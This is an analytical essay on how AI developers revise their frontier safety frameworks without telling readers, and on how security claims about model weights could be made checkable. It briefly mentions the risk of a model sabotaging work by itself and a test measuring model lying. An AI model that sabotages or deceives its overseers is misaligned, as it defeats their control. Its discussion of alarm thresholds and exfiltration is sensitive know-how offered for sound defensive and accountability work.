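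For each commitment, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer text and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. A change counts as material if it alters any of the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. That account could be a changelog, an announcement, or a redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked.

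| Code | Change | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta may now release a high-risk model with mitigations; before, it would not release one | The change log gives the old rule and the new one |
| Partially announced | Microsoft discusses its framework every twelve months instead of every six | It is "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling outside research and government access | None of the twelve items in the change log mentions it |

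Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The strict rate also counts the partly announced changes and is 64%. It ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

The rates fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The higher rates are the right ones for a reader who cares about one particular promise, such as a limit on access to weights.

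Across all twelve pairs, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the main text. The 230 include 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and the share is 70% without them. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those are included, the 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes.

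Developers were less open about weakening statements than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the general subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear whether the statement had become weaker or stronger.

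Security commitments account for 34 of the material changes. For 29 of these, the developer published an account of the revision. The accounts describe 13 of the changes clearly, mention 9 vaguely and omit 7. The rate of silence is 55% on the strict reading, which counts vague mentions as silence, and 24% on the lenient one. The sample is too small to tell whether developers announce security changes any better than other changes, since the 95% interval for the strict rate runs from 38% to 72%.

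### How far to trust the numbers

One person designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass of coding and all the checks on it, so no second human has coded the documents independently. Anthropic is also one of the developers studied. Zhu did not test whether this affected the results, but calls the lack of independent human coding the study's most consequential limitation and released the coding materials so that others can code the documents themselves.

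The models' answers agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change. On the second question, two models' answers for a sample of fifty commitments had agreement scores with Zhu's of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments after comparing the model runs, and corrected some again after a further blind check. These corrections lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu decided that developers had at least hinted at many changes first coded as silent. The strict rate of roughly two-thirds is therefore more robust than the lenient rate of three in ten.

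Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether 64% is high. Banks and drug companies also revise their published policies, and their changelogs may be no better. Zhu makes no claim about motive. Whoever writes a changelog may list the changes the company intended and overlook other sentences that changed along the way.

The measure also gives no score to a developer who explains nothing. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its changes don't enter the 64%. If those changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71% and the lenient rate about 43%.

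### xAI's claim about thieves

xAI's last revision removed the boldest outcome statement in any of the frameworks.

| | xAI, 30 December 2025 | xAI, 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What xAI says of its security standards | They are "sufficient to prevent" theft of critical model information | They are "adopted based on" NIST 800-171 and "supported by" SOC 2 Type II evaluations |
| Attackers | "a motivated non-state actor" | Non-state actors, insiders, states and others, in a Security Goal that xAI doesn't promise to publish |
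| Named controls | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | The same three |

Both versions of the sentence begin with xAI saying that it has implemented "appropriate information security standards", a claim nobody could refute. xAI replaced the part that a single theft by a criminal gang would have refuted.

The new text is better in some ways. An insider could check the Security Goal document, and it covers insiders and states, which the old sentence did not. The old claim was also hard to believe, and a company that can't support a claim should withdraw it. But xAI gave no reason for the change, so readers can't tell whether it found the claim to be false, took legal advice, or reorganised the document around the EU Code.

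Zhu notes that in the same revision xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying in the MASK test, a limit outsiders had used in 2025 to accuse the company of ignoring its own framework. xAI now says only that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk.

SB 53 was in force when xAI revised its framework in June. If the revision was a "material modification", the law required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the revision and found no published explanation. However, Zhu's test applies to individual commitments, while the law refers to the framework as a whole and doesn't define "material", so the attorney general would have to argue that the revision qualified.

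### Anthropic's insiders

Unlike xAI, Anthropic told readers exactly what it had changed when it revised its framework in May 2025. It reworded a footnote about which employees its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop.

| | Anthropic, version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders the controls should address | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from people with no access to systems that process weights |
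| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Anyone who has such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |
| Main text | "Internal employees" are in scope | The same |

If an engineer with temporary access to those systems had copied the weights for money, Anthropic would have had to explain how it still met the standard under the March wording, though it could have pointed to the word "most". Under the May wording, the standard did not require protection against that engineer.

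Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website. Eight days later, on 22 May, it announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). As far as the public record shows, the March wording never applied to a model, so nobody had a chance to test it.

Critics immediately asked why Anthropic changed the standard a week before it applied if its safeguards already met it. There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have been able to meet the old standard for a while with measures too burdensome to keep up, or it may have concluded that the old wording committed it to more security than the risk called for. Without the internal assessments from the weeks before 14 May, outsiders can't tell whether one of these explanations is right or the safeguards would have failed the old standard.

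Anthropic's reasons addressed the risk but not the timing. In its changelog, Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 depended more on people tricking the model than on stealing it, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights didn't much affect the risk. ASL-3 also covered models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

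The critics had answers to each of these:

- **The weapons scenario.** A thief might take the model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people with worse intentions.
- **The number of employees.** Nobody outside knew how many people could request access, and Anthropic hadn't defined "systems that process model weights". If most of its engineers qualified, the exception was large.
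- **Automated research.** A rival who stole a model that can do a junior researcher's work could use it to speed up its own AI development.

They also pointed out that hackers often get in through an employee's account, so a company with weak defences against its own staff may also have weak defences against criminals, who were still in scope.

Employees also lost a way to check the standard. A security engineer at Anthropic could once test it by asking, "Could I take the weights myself?" Under the new wording, an engineer with access who answered yes would have no breach to report.

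In Zhu's study, this revision has a silent rate of zero because Anthropic published a redline and Zhu treats every redlined revision as fully disclosed. The score is correct as a measure of disclosure, but a revision disclosed on the developer's website can still make a promise much weaker.

Anthropic has since addressed this kind of revision in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of goals that accompanies its voluntary policy. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it can't carry it out. This commitment would be hard to refute, since it concerns the company's motives. But Anthropic also keeps an archive of its earlier goals, so anyone can at least see when a goal has become easier.

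### Anthropic's audits

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy described how Anthropic expected auditors to examine its ASL-3 security. Version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, has no such passage. The nearest equivalent is in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the document Anthropic uses for SB 53.

| | Anthropic, scaling policy 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic, compliance framework 2, July 2026, as Zhu quotes it |
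|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | Develop plans to audit the security programme and share the findings with management | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
| Test of the controls | Auditors check a sample to see whether they work | No method given |
| Testers | Independent red-teamers, well known in the industry and recognised in competitions | "Penetration testing", with no description of the testers |
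| Check on the risk analysis | Independent validation of threat modelling and risk assessment | "Third party risk assessments" |

The last row is a weaker match than it seems, because security staff normally use "third party risk assessment" for checks on a company's suppliers, not for an outsider's check on the company's own analysis.

The change is partly an improvement. In the old policy, Anthropic committed only to developing plans. It now writes that the tests and reviews take place, and does so in a document that California can enforce. But an auditor has much less to compare with practice.

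Zhu coded this change as a silent relocation. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long and explains at length why the company loosened promises it didn't think it could keep alone. It doesn't mention that the audit commitments were gone or direct readers to the compliance framework. Zhu first recorded the commitments as removed, and changed this after all three model re-runs matched them with the shorter statement. The two texts therefore differ enough that a careful reader can miss the connection.

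Outside readers can no longer trace how the shorter statement developed. Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025 and revised it in March, June and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Anthropic's changelog for the framework lists no change to the security section. If the changelog is complete, the sentence about independent review has been there since December 2025, two months before the longer version was removed from the voluntary policy. Readers cannot confirm this without the earlier versions.

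### Reasons or a list

When a developer revises its framework, SB 53 requires it to justify the change, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet both requirements with one sentence about a whole class of commitments, leaving readers to find the individual commitments themselves.

Anthropic's compliance framework has an entry of this type. In June 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This gives a reason for the revision but doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had described a change to its voluntary policy in the same words, but it published a redline of that change, so readers can see what was revised. They can't do this for the compliance framework, which has legal force, because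 the previous text is no longer available.

Zhu proposes a duty of enumeration, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each. The list would have to be in a form that readers can check against the text, such as a redline.

Listing changes as separate items may leave fewer of them silent than writing a longer account, but the evidence is only suggestive. On the strict reading, 67% of the changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 were silent despite a 14,000-word account, compared with 48% for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which had a 358-word account with six separate items. Across the eight revisions, the silent rate tended to fall as the number of items rose, though Microsoft also listed six items and had the highest rate. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's version 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five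 material changes while the company's prose accounts missed two. The legal duty to justify changes has had no visible effect so far. The silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to support a conclusion about the law.

An enumeration duty would have required xAI to state that it was withdrawing its claim to stop non-state thieves, and reporters and customers would probably have asked about it. Anthropic would have had to state that it had moved and shortened its audit commitments. The duty would have made no difference to the footnote on insiders, because Anthropic had already published that change and its direction. A requirement to give notice before a weaker promise takes effect would have been more relevant there, but neither law contains one.

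The proposal has practical difficulties. A redline is easy to read when a developer has edited a few sentences, but after a complete rewrite like version 3.0, almost every line would appear as a deletion or an insertion. Zhu also warns that a developer could comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to work out which ones matter. Deciding whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment would also cause disputes. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 54 did both, and a company's lawyers will prefer "clarified" to "weakened" because an official list of weakened promises could end up in court.

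The AI Office could already calculate each signatory's silent rate without a new law, because it receives all their updated frameworks. California has no equivalent source and must rely on what developers publish, and developers sometimes replace a file without changing its label. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most corrected typing errors or broken links, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its framework's scope while still calling the file version 1.1. The framework then covered only models that exceed the most capable ones, and no longer those that equal them.

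## How could a statement be made checkable without helping attackers?

Developers have one good reason to describe their security vaguely, because attackers can read the framework too. Details that help an auditor check a statement might also help an attacker, depending on what kind of facts they are. People were debating which security details are safe to publish long before AI developers had model weights to protect.

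### What helps an attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the enemy doesn't have the key. A lost key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. AES, the encryption method that Amazon names in its framework, is a public standard that anyone can study, so Amazon didn't help attackers by naming it.

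A company's defences also include alarms, guards, employees and buggy software, and it isn't obvious that Kerckhoffs's principle covers those. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, tried to work out how far it extends. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, begins with two slogans that conflict. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, and American wartime posters said that loose lips sink ships. He sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

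| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: many readers find and fix the bugs | Public domain: everybody knows it already |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw that many organisations have to fix | Military: a map of the booby traps |

Swire concludes that secrecy tends to work better when defenders know who their own people are and can order them to fix things, while openness tends to work better when the people at risk are many strangers who can't be warned privately. By that test, a frontier developer's internal defences are more like a military base's than like those of open-source software. The developer employs its defenders and can message them directly, and publishing its firewall rules wouldn't attract thousands of volunteers to improve them.

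Frameworks also have readers who want to know whether the developer is defending its weights. Swire counts accountability among the long-run benefits of disclosure, and it is probably the main one for a document required by law. So for each fact, a drafter can ask how much it would help a thief and how much it would help someone checking the developer's security.

In the draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) uses physical defences to explain why some secrets keep their value and others don't. A high wall is visible from far away and still works when attackers know its height. A pit covered with leaves works until somebody falls in and tells others. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there, so secrecy about monitoring lasts much longer than secrecy about most other defences.

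A company could publish a hard limit on its outgoing traffic but should hide the settings of its alarms. If its equipment physically can't send more than 10 megabytes a second, a thief who knows the limit still can't copy model weights any faster. But if an alarm sounds at 5 megabytes a second, a thief who knows that figure can send the data at 4 megabytes a second and copy a 2-terabyte model in under six days without setting off the alarm. The company could also hide the limit and publish only its effect, such as "copying any of our largest models out over the network would take at least 30 days", provided that the limit applies to all exits from the network combined.

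The table sorts the facts a framework might contain in this way.

| Fact | Help to a thief | Help to a checker | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control exists | Little | Some | Framework |
| Which models, copies and staff it covers | Little, unless it points to a gap | A lot | Framework, with specific gaps in a confidential annex |
| Test results in total | Little | A lot | Framework or periodic report |
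| Alarm settings and the position of decoys | A lot | Some | Annex |
| Configurations and suppliers | A lot | Some | Annex |
| Flaws that are still open | A great deal | A lot | Auditor or regulator now, public after repair |

Secrecy also matters more for some systems than for others. Aitel (2004), a security specialist who debated Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as it takes to break it. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access. Each is right about some of a frontier developer's systems. Anyone can probe the login pages every day, so hiding how they work does little to protect them. Hardly anyone can probe the servers that hold the weights without risking discovery, so details about those servers are more useful to a thief.

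### What developers have already told everyone

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues found that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, and they infer that the others could disclose more without giving up security. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. No company met all three, so nobody has tested how doing so would affect security, and the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that the disclosures did no harm. A better argument is that the indicators cover only whether a company has a protected environment, a programme against insider threats and a limit on access, which is of little use to a thief.

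Anthropic has gone much further than the indicators required. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards, it explains how it controls access to weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The report also lists six routes that a thief might take, from stolen laptops to compromised suppliers, and mentions honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

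An attacker learns from this that stealing one employee's password probably won't be enough, and that any tempting file might be a decoy. Both facts are more likely to discourage a thief than to help one. Anthropic left out the facts that would help, such as the number of people who can approve a request, the bandwidth limit and the location of the decoys. It says it buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors but sensibly doesn't name them, because a thief could attack a vendor instead.

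Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" and said it was working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It evidently decided that disclosing the existence of exceptions, without saying where they were, was an acceptable risk. Publishing the number of exceptions as well would let readers check Anthropic's progress, and would help an attacker hardly more than the original admission did.

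OpenAI offers a smaller precedent. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says it has described "high-level details about the security architecture of our research supercomputers", the machines that probably hold its unreleased models.

Companies keep secrets from competitors as well as from thieves. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article, treats competition as a separate motive for secrecy with its own logic. A developer might hide how many researchers work with its weights to keep rivals from learning the size of the team. That can be a legitimate reason, but it isn't a security reason. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the justification for a redaction, so a developer that redacts for commercial reasons should say so.

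### How to draft the sentence

The easiest way to start is with the failure. A drafter can ask what an auditor might find that would embarrass the company, and then write the sentence that this finding would contradict. A finished statement needs seven items, which are the five parts of a checkable statement plus exceptions and a consequence:

- **Scope:** which models, which copies and whose computers.
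- **Property:** what is true of them, in words that don't depend on the company's opinion.
- **Threshold:** a number, or "every" or "none".
- **Date:** the period that the statement covers.
- **Exceptions:** how many there are and who can grant them.
- **Checker:** who looked, and at what.
- **Consequence:** what the company will publish if the statement turns out to be false, and how soon.

A checkable statement should give the number of exceptions to a control, because nearly every control has some. A company that says a control applies in "every" case makes a false statement if it has overlooked an emergency procedure. The phrase "by default" avoids that error but allows any number of exceptions. The company can put the details of the exceptions in a confidential annex.

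A promise to disclose thefts publicly matters because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a theft that injures nobody. Without that promise, a statement about theft could be false for years without any reader finding out.

### Three sentences rewritten

All the figures in these rewrites are invented, and nothing in them describes the companies' real security.

The boldest claim in any framework was the one in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which called the company's standards "sufficient to prevent" theft by "a motivated non-state actor". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer contains it. The company could have kept a narrower version:

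> "We put the chance that anyone other than a government will copy the full weights of one of our unpublished models between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2027 at 5% or less. This covers copies on our own computers and our hosting companies' computers. From January to June 2026, ten testers from [named firm] spent $1 million trying to steal a decoy file that we guard exactly as we guard those weights, and failed. They did not try bribery or threats, or attack our hosting companies. If anyone steals the weights, we will announce it within 30 days of closing the route they used, and no later than 120 days after we discover the theft. Unless we can show that a government was responsible, we will count the theft as a failure of this estimate."

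The last sentence requires the company to prove that a state was responsible before blaming one. The test's budget and team size match those of RAND's third category of attacker, so a reader can see which attackers the test imitated.

A thief would learn that ten competent people failed and that nobody tested bribery. But a thief could have guessed that bribery wasn't tested, because hired testers can't lawfully bribe or threaten a client's staff the way a real thief would. If the testers had skipped a particular data centre, a thief would learn something new from a public statement naming it. The company should then say publicly that the test left out part of its systems, and name the site only in the annex.

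OpenAI mentions multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls. A version that commits the company might say:

> "From 1 January to 30 June 2026, no employee or contractor obtained access to the weights of any unpublished model, including checkpoints, unless a second person from a different team had approved that request. There were four exceptions, all in emergencies, and our head of security reviewed each one within three days. Automated processes that load weights to run a model do not need approval for each transfer. [Named auditor] drew 59 requests at random from our records for the period and found a valid second approval for every one that needed it. We will keep this rule until we publish a change to it. If we find accesses that broke it, we will state how many in our next half-yearly report."

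A security team would most want to cut the sentence about automated processes, because it suggests that a thief should target a machine's account instead of a person's. The sentence would help a thief, but only a little. A popular model runs on thousands of chips, and any thief skilled enough to attack them knows that nobody approves each loading of the model by hand. Without the sentence, the routine operation of OpenAI's servers would contradict the statement every day. The list of automated accounts and the procedure for declaring an emergency would help a thief much more, so they belong in the annex.

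In its compliance framework, Anthropic says that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". Its 2025 report was a little more specific. There Anthropic said it would continue to engage third parties to review its risk assessments, the resulting changes to the design of its security measures, and how effective the measures were. It added that earlier audits had led to important suggestions for improving the design. A checkable version might combine the two:

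> "Between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, [named firm] tested all 112 controls listed in our confidential annex, in our own offices and in the cloud environments that hold our weights. It found that 105 had worked throughout the year. We have repaired the other seven, and the firm has retested them. The firm also reviewed our assessment of who might steal the weights and how, and its signed summary is on our website. It will complete the next review by 30 June 2027. If it does not, or if any control that fails a test remains unrepaired for 90 days, we will say so on the same page within ten days."

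A thief would learn that one control in sixteen failed at some point and that all of them now work, but not which ones failed. A customer or a legislator would learn much more, including that the reviewer found problems, which is often a sign that the reviewer checked the controls.

### What 59 clean samples show

The auditor in the OpenAI rewrite checked 59 requests because that is the smallest sample that, with no failures, supports a failure rate under 5% at 95% confidence. If 5% of all accesses lacked a proper approval, the chance that 59 randomly chosen accesses were all in order would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So if the auditor finds no failures, either the true failure rate is below 5% or something with less than a 5% chance has happened, which is what 95% confidence means here. With a sample of 58, the chance would be 0.051, slightly above the 5% limit.

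The method is cheap for large failure rates and expensive for small ones:

| True failure rate | Chance that 59 samples include at least one failure | Clean samples needed to support a lower rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A rate under 5% isn't very reassuring by itself. If staff made 10,000 requests in the period, there could still have been several hundred unapproved accesses, and a thief needs only one. But the sample can rule out that staff mostly ignore the approval rule, which is useful to know when the company has otherwise said only that access is "tightly managed".

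A program can check the whole log in minutes for something simple, such as whether each entry has two names on it, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Sampling is for questions that take a person some time, such as whether the reason was good and whether the approver read it. Neither method finds an intruder who got to the weights without creating a log entry. To look for one, the auditor would have to compare the log with other records, such as network traffic.

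A company can also cheat by taking several samples and reporting only a clean one. If 2% of accesses were faulty, a sample of 59 would come out clean about 30% of the time, so a company that kept trying would need three or four attempts on average. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, and report how many samples it drew and any failures it found. One failure in 59 supports only a claim that the failure rate is under about 8%. To support a claim that it is under 5%, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one failure.

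A company can make its statement checkable without naming a system. The public needs the period, the kind of access, the rule, the size of the sample, the number of failures and the name of the auditor. The total number of requests would give a thief or a rival some idea of how many people work with the weights. The company can leave it out, because the calculation barely depends on it when the total is large. The auditor needs to know the total, and should confirm that the log was complete enough to sample.

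### A confidential annex with a public fingerprint

A developer has to record the alarm settings, the list of automated accounts and the names of the 112 controls somewhere. It could keep them in a confidential annex, but the public would then have only the developer's word that the annex hadn't changed since it was written. xAI's Security Goal, which the company doesn't promise to publish, has this weakness.

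A cryptographic hash removes it. A hash function such as SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make a second file that produces the same string. The developer would use it like this:

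1. It writes the annex and computes its hash.
2. It prints the hash in the published framework, next to the date.
3. When a regulator, auditor or court later asks for the annex, the developer hands over the file.
4. The recipient computes the hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, this is the text that existed when the developer published the framework.

Short annexes need an extra precaution. If the annex consisted only of the sentence "Our alarm sounds at 5 megabytes a second," a thief who guessed the wording could use a laptop to compute the hash for every whole number from 1 to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched the published one. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, because the thief would then have to guess that number too. If the developer hashes each section separately, each with its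 own random number, it can later show an investigator the section on approvals without revealing the one on alarms.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes a similar Anthropic recommendation for training data, under which a person would check a random sample and an unalterable audit trail would show that the data used in training was the data somebody had inspected. For weight security, a sample and a hash would serve the same two purposes.

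The hash would show whether the text had changed, but not whether it was true or any good. A developer could publish the hash of an annex that promises "appropriate measures", so an auditor would have to read the annex and state publicly what kinds of detail it contains, for example that it lists every control and gives a numerical limit for outgoing traffic. The developer could also claim to have lost the file. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, but this would not clearly apply to an annex that was never part of the framework, so the framework should describe the annex as part of itself. Depositing a copy with the auditor would be even safer.

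With the hash in the public text, officials in Brussels and California could also confirm that the developer had given them the same annex.

### METR's example framework

Companies can copy METR's example framework, which METR wrote as if it were a developer and released for anyone to reuse. METR doesn't endorse it as good practice, and says in the November 2025 version that it doesn't believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. It is still the closest thing to a shared template, and its revisions are instructive.

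METR defines dangerous abilities precisely. The August 2025 version puts a model in its highest cyber tier if the model succeeds half the time on hacking problems that take a median human expert eight hours, so an outside tester could show that a company had misjudged its model. The security passage in the same version lists 23 objectives. One is to "Track all copies of model weights across all devices and locations", and a single untracked copy would show that this objective hadn't been met. Eight others begin with "Reduce the risk of", and almost any effort would satisfy those. The example company commits only to designing its measures to uphold the objectives "and/or industry best practices", so even the untracked copy wouldn't clearly break a promise.

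In the November version, the example company now says it will implement "at least RAND SL3 security mitigations" whenever it has a model that matches or exceeds every model whose weights are public, and will keep them until it securely deletes or openly releases the weights. The promise therefore has a defined scope, start and end. An auditor could compare the company's measures with RAND's benchmark for SL3, although RAND didn't write its benchmarks as a compliance test. However, the passage still mentions "each of the goals below" but no longer itemises the objectives. METR leaves a bracketed instruction for the company to describe its own security goal and measures. If a company deleted the instruction and kept the rest, its framework would include the sentence "Our security mitigations are adequate".

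A precise promise about the strongest attackers may have to be revised if nobody can keep it, as METR's example shows. In an earlier version, based on the third draft of the EU Code, METR required the example company to reach SL4 or better before developing a model that could largely automate AI research. The same passage noted that such security measures "have not yet been developed". By August METR had changed the requirement to SL3 "or higher", though it had also redefined the research threshold. Any developer that had copied the earlier text would have had to stop its research, break its promise or revise the document.

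Of the seven items, METR's November security passage includes a scope, a property and dates. It lists no exceptions, names no checker beyond "independent external experts", whose assurance the company will "seek", and doesn't say what the company will publish after a failure. METR could have included a publication rule, because its August version has one for outside evaluators. Under that rule, the company may not delay or block publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A company could apply nearly the same rule to its security auditors.

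### Would the lawyers allow it?

The most likely reason that none of this will happen is legal. A company lawyer who reads the OpenAI rewrite will see a rule that one careless engineer could break, with no good-faith defence under SB 53, and will suggest using "e.g." to make it an example instead.

The liability under SB 53 is small, however. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to analysts for the California Assembly. Other laws could cost a company more, but a drafter can reduce its liability under all these laws without returning to vague wording.

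A developer can report results in the past tense. "The auditor found no failures in 59 requests" stays true whatever engineers do later. If the auditor was mistaken, SB 53's good-faith exemption for false statements should protect a company that reasonably relied on the audit. A framework can't consist entirely of past results, because the law requires it to describe the developer's approach, but the riskiest numbers can be reported this way.

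For standing rules, the company can include a tolerance and a time for repair: "A second person will approve at least 99% of requests, and we will investigate every other case within five working days." One missed approval then doesn't break the commitment. The company must be able to defend the tolerance in public, since a 99% rule allows 100 of every 10,000 requests to go without approval. Somebody must also be able to test it. At 95% confidence, a claim of 99% needs 299 clean samples, compared with 59 for a claim of 95%.

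Precise rules are also easier to obey. An engineer told to get approval from someone in another team knows what to do, but one told to manage access "tightly" has to guess. A company that gives its staff the precise rule but publishes the vague one has chosen to run the risk of a breach without letting outsiders see it.

Legislators could remove most of the remaining fear by protecting developers that report their own breaches. California could, for example, waive the penalty for a broken control statement if the developer finds the breach, publishes it within a fixed time and repairs it. The waiver should not cover breaches that somebody else finds first. Without some change like this, a company that writes precise statements takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid, so few are likely to volunteer.

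### Old statements and easy numbers

Precise claims go out of date, as security teams will object, but readers can see how old a claim is if it has a date. An undated claim such as "we encrypt our weights" may have stopped being true without readers being able to tell. Developers could put facts that seldom change, such as the rule about a second approval, in the framework, and facts that change often, such as test results, in a periodic report. They already publish suitable reports, such as the ones that SB 53 requires with each new model. OpenAI also already undertakes to publish material changes to its framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days, so correcting an outdated rule would add little work.

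A harder objection is that companies will count whatever is easy to count. For example, Anthropic anticipated in its ASL-3 standard that 5 to 10% of employees would need to work on security, and it reported 5.2%. The figure is dated, and somebody with the staff list could check it. But it includes "security-adjacent roles", which Anthropic defines, and without them it might have fallen below 5%. More importantly, a company could hire many security staff and still leave the weights on an open server.

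The same could happen to second approvals. If a company publishes the share of requests that had one, its staff will learn to approve everything quickly, and the figure will reach 100% while the control becomes worthless. The company's security team can test for this by submitting fake requests with bad reasons and counting how many the approvers refuse. "Approvers refused 37 of 40 fake requests" is less flattering than "100% of requests had two approvals", but much more useful. A thief who reads it learns that a bad request has perhaps one chance in thirteen of getting through and will otherwise alert the security team.

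No choice of numbers removes the problem entirely. A company that publishes only one result should publish the result from a red team that chooses its own methods, because that test is the hardest to game. The sampling figures are better as a supplement.

### Does a published failure mark a target?

There is good evidence that publishing weaknesses can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Attacks can now follow publication very quickly. SC Media's commentary *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* recounts how in December 2025 attackers used published code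 for a flaw called React2Shell against more than 50 organisations within hours, before the organisations could patch their systems.

In these cases, a flaw in widely used software stays open on thousands of machines until each owner fixes it, and owners often learn of it from the publication. But a developer that discovers readable weights on a disk can fix the problem itself, without first alerting others, so it can have the auditor retest the repair and only then publish. The rewrites above rely on this order, with an outer time limit so that publication can't be put off indefinitely. If the fault takes longer than that to fix, the company should publish that a repair is overdue, without saying where.

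Even repaired statements could help attackers. If every developer published its failure rate, a thief could start with the one that had the worst record. A well-funded state service probably makes such comparisons already from its own reconnaissance, but a criminal group might not. Swire's reasoning about walls suggests a partial benefit, since a good published record may deter the same group from attacking that developer. The thieves would then go to the weakest developer, which would harm it but also give it a strong reason to improve.

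A successful theft is the failure companies will least want to announce. The thief already knows about it and gains little from the announcement if the developer has since closed the route used to take the file. Other developers may have the same weakness, particularly if they rent computers from the same hosting company, so the developer should warn them privately as soon as it understands what happened. This case belongs in the information-sharing box of Swire's table, where the facts help both attackers and defenders a lot and the order in which people hear them matters most.
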